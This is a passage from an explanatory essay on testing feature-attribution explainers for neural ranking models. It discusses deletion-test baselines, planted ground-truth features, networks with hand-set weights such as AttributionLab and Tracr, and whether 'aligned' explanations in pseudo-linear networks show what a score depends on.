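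It is also odd to blame a model for its own outputs when testing faithfulness, because even a strange score for an impossible document is a fact about the ranker. The problem is that the test used impossible documents, while the explanation may have been about ordinary ones. The error could therefore come from the explainer, the reference or the test.

His claim about interpretable models is partly right. If the reference comes from the coefficients of the model being explained, we don't need to check whether the model learned the intended rule. But a mismatch in the baseline can still make a good explainer look bad, which may have happened with the logistic regressions with categorical features.

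Akhavan Rahnama's comparison has this weakness. He objects that a deletion test with average replacement values gives zero to any feature that is already average, but the reference he prefers, $w_jx_j$, gives zero to any feature whose value is 0. Both results are correct for their baselines, which are the feature's average for the deletion test and 0 for $w_jx_j$.

He acknowledges that an explainer that succeeds on an interpretable model may not work on black boxes, and that each type of model needs its own reference. A practical way to find what is at fault is to change one possible cause at a time, for example by running the same explainer and test on a network whose workings are known.

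### Planted features guarantee nothing by themselves

It might seem easiest to get such a network by generating relevance grades from two chosen features, training a ranker on those grades and treating the two features as the reference.

Amiri, Weber and colleagues did something similar with classifiers in *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*. In one dataset, an equation over job status, credit score and debt determined whether to accept a loan. They trained two networks that classified all 54 cases correctly, then compared LIME's explanations of the networks with linear models fitted to the equation's data.

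LIME put all three features in the reference's order in 17.9% of cases, if the reported average is a proportion. A random order would match 16.7% of the time. LIME may be at fault, but the networks may also have learned a rule other than the equation. The labels record only whether the equation's result reached 32, and many other functions would give the same labels in all 54 cases.

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) found a clear case of a network that did not use some of the planted features. They created images in which objects at the centre and at the edge both counted as relevant, but a network trained on these images reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An explainer that correctly gave no importance to the centre would have lost points, because the planted answer included the centre. Zhang and colleagues connect this with the Rashomon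 effect, in which many equally accurate models use different information.

Planting features works better if the researcher also tests the ranker on documents in which those features vary independently, because a ranker that had learned to use only one of two correlated features would then make mistakes. But even a perfect ranking of these documents does not determine how much each feature contributes to the score, since an increasing transformation of the score can change the contributions without changing the ranking.

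### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues avoid relying on training by choosing the weights themselves. Their main network, with 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, identifies the most common of several colours in an image by counting pixels. For whole numbers, it detects the value $N$ with

$$I_N(x)=\mathrm{relu}\bigl(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x)\bigr),$$

$$I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{relu}\bigl(\mathrm{relu}(x-i)-\mathrm{relu}(x-i-1)\bigr).$$

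$I_{>i}$ is 1 for whole numbers above $i$ and 0 otherwise, so $I_N$ is 1 only when $x=N$. Three such detectors, one each for red, green and blue, identify a colour. The rest of the network adds up the matching pixels, and by design every pixel of a given colour counts equally.

DeepSHAP highlighted the right pixels in this network, but it gave some positive attributions and others negative ones, even when the pixels were close together and had similar colours. Zhang and colleagues could trace the error to DeepSHAP because they knew what the network computed.

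They also added spare channels that respond to any colour outside the design and interfere with the counting. This imitates a trained network's unpredictable behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. They report that these channels make conventional deletion tests unreliable, and here too they could be sure of the cause.

Hand-set weights could make a gradient method fail because inputs fall exactly on a corner of the function, which seldom happens in trained networks. $I_N$ rises from 0 at $N-1$ to a peak of 1 at $N$, then falls back to 0 at $N+1$. Every pixel of a target colour is exactly at the peak, where the slope is undefined. Software that treats the slope of a ReLU as 0 at zero would report a slope of 1 there, suggesting that a higher value would increase the output, when any change would reduce it.

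Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the test as one-sided. An explainer that fails it does not work on every network of that type, but one that passes may still fail on other networks. A catalogue of explanation tests from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists small networks with manually set parameters, linear models and decision trees as models with a known rationale.

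For transformers, *Tracr* (2023) automates the process with a compiler that turns human-readable programs into weights. A researcher could compile a simple ranker that counts the document tokens that match the query. The paper lists lack of realism as a limitation of compiled models, and states that people are unlikely ever to compile a full language model this way. InterpBench, a later collection of test models, instead contains transformers trained to implement known circuits, so their weights look more like those of ordinary models.

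Even a known program does not determine the reference attribution. If the compiled ranker outputs 1 when at least one token matches, it behaves like $\max(x_1,x_2)$ on a document with two matching tokens. Deletion and Shapley values again give different attributions in this case.

### When there may be no attribution to recover

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, question whether most networks produce attributions on the way to a prediction. If a network produces none, they argue, every attribution for it is a rationalisation, and an explainer has nothing to recover.

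Their remedy is to build networks that compute an attribution first and then use it directly. In a pseudo-linear network, one part computes a coefficient $\pi_j(x)$ for each feature, and the last step is

$$F(x)=a+\sum_j \pi_j(x)\,x_j.$$

Lobet and Chiaromonte call an explanation aligned if it consists of the numbers that the model combines with the features in a simple final step. The sub-scores of an additive ranker come close to this standard, because the network computes them and then adds them up. Effective weights reproduce the score exactly but do not meet the standard, because the network never computes them as a step towards the score. Lobet and Chiaromonte exclude another type of network for a similar reason, since its linear form appears only after someone rewrites the formula.

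Their argument is a good reason to doubt that a deep ranker contains one true attribution, but it does not make all attributions arbitrary. The drop in score when a feature is set to 0 is well defined whether or not the network ever calculated it, and so is a Shapley value with a stated baseline. An explainer that estimates either quantity can still be right or wrong.

Alignment also does not guarantee that an attribution shows what the score depends on. Suppose both features are positive and a pseudo-linear network learns the coefficients $\pi(x)=(x_2/x_1,\,0)$. The score is then $(x_2/x_1)\,x_1=x_2$. The explanation is perfectly aligned and attributes the whole score to feature 1, but changing feature 1 has no effect on the score.

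Lobet and Chiaromonte recognise that aligned explanations can fail in other ways and add further criteria. One of them, sufficiency, requires the network to give the same prediction when each input feature is multiplied by its coefficient. The faulty explanation would fail this check, because the document (2, 1) becomes (1, 0), which scores 0 instead of 1. But applied literally to a ranker's score, the check would also reject a correct explanation of the one-feature ranker $F=2x$. At $x=1$ the score is 2, but multiplying the feature by its coefficient changes the input to 2, which scores 4.
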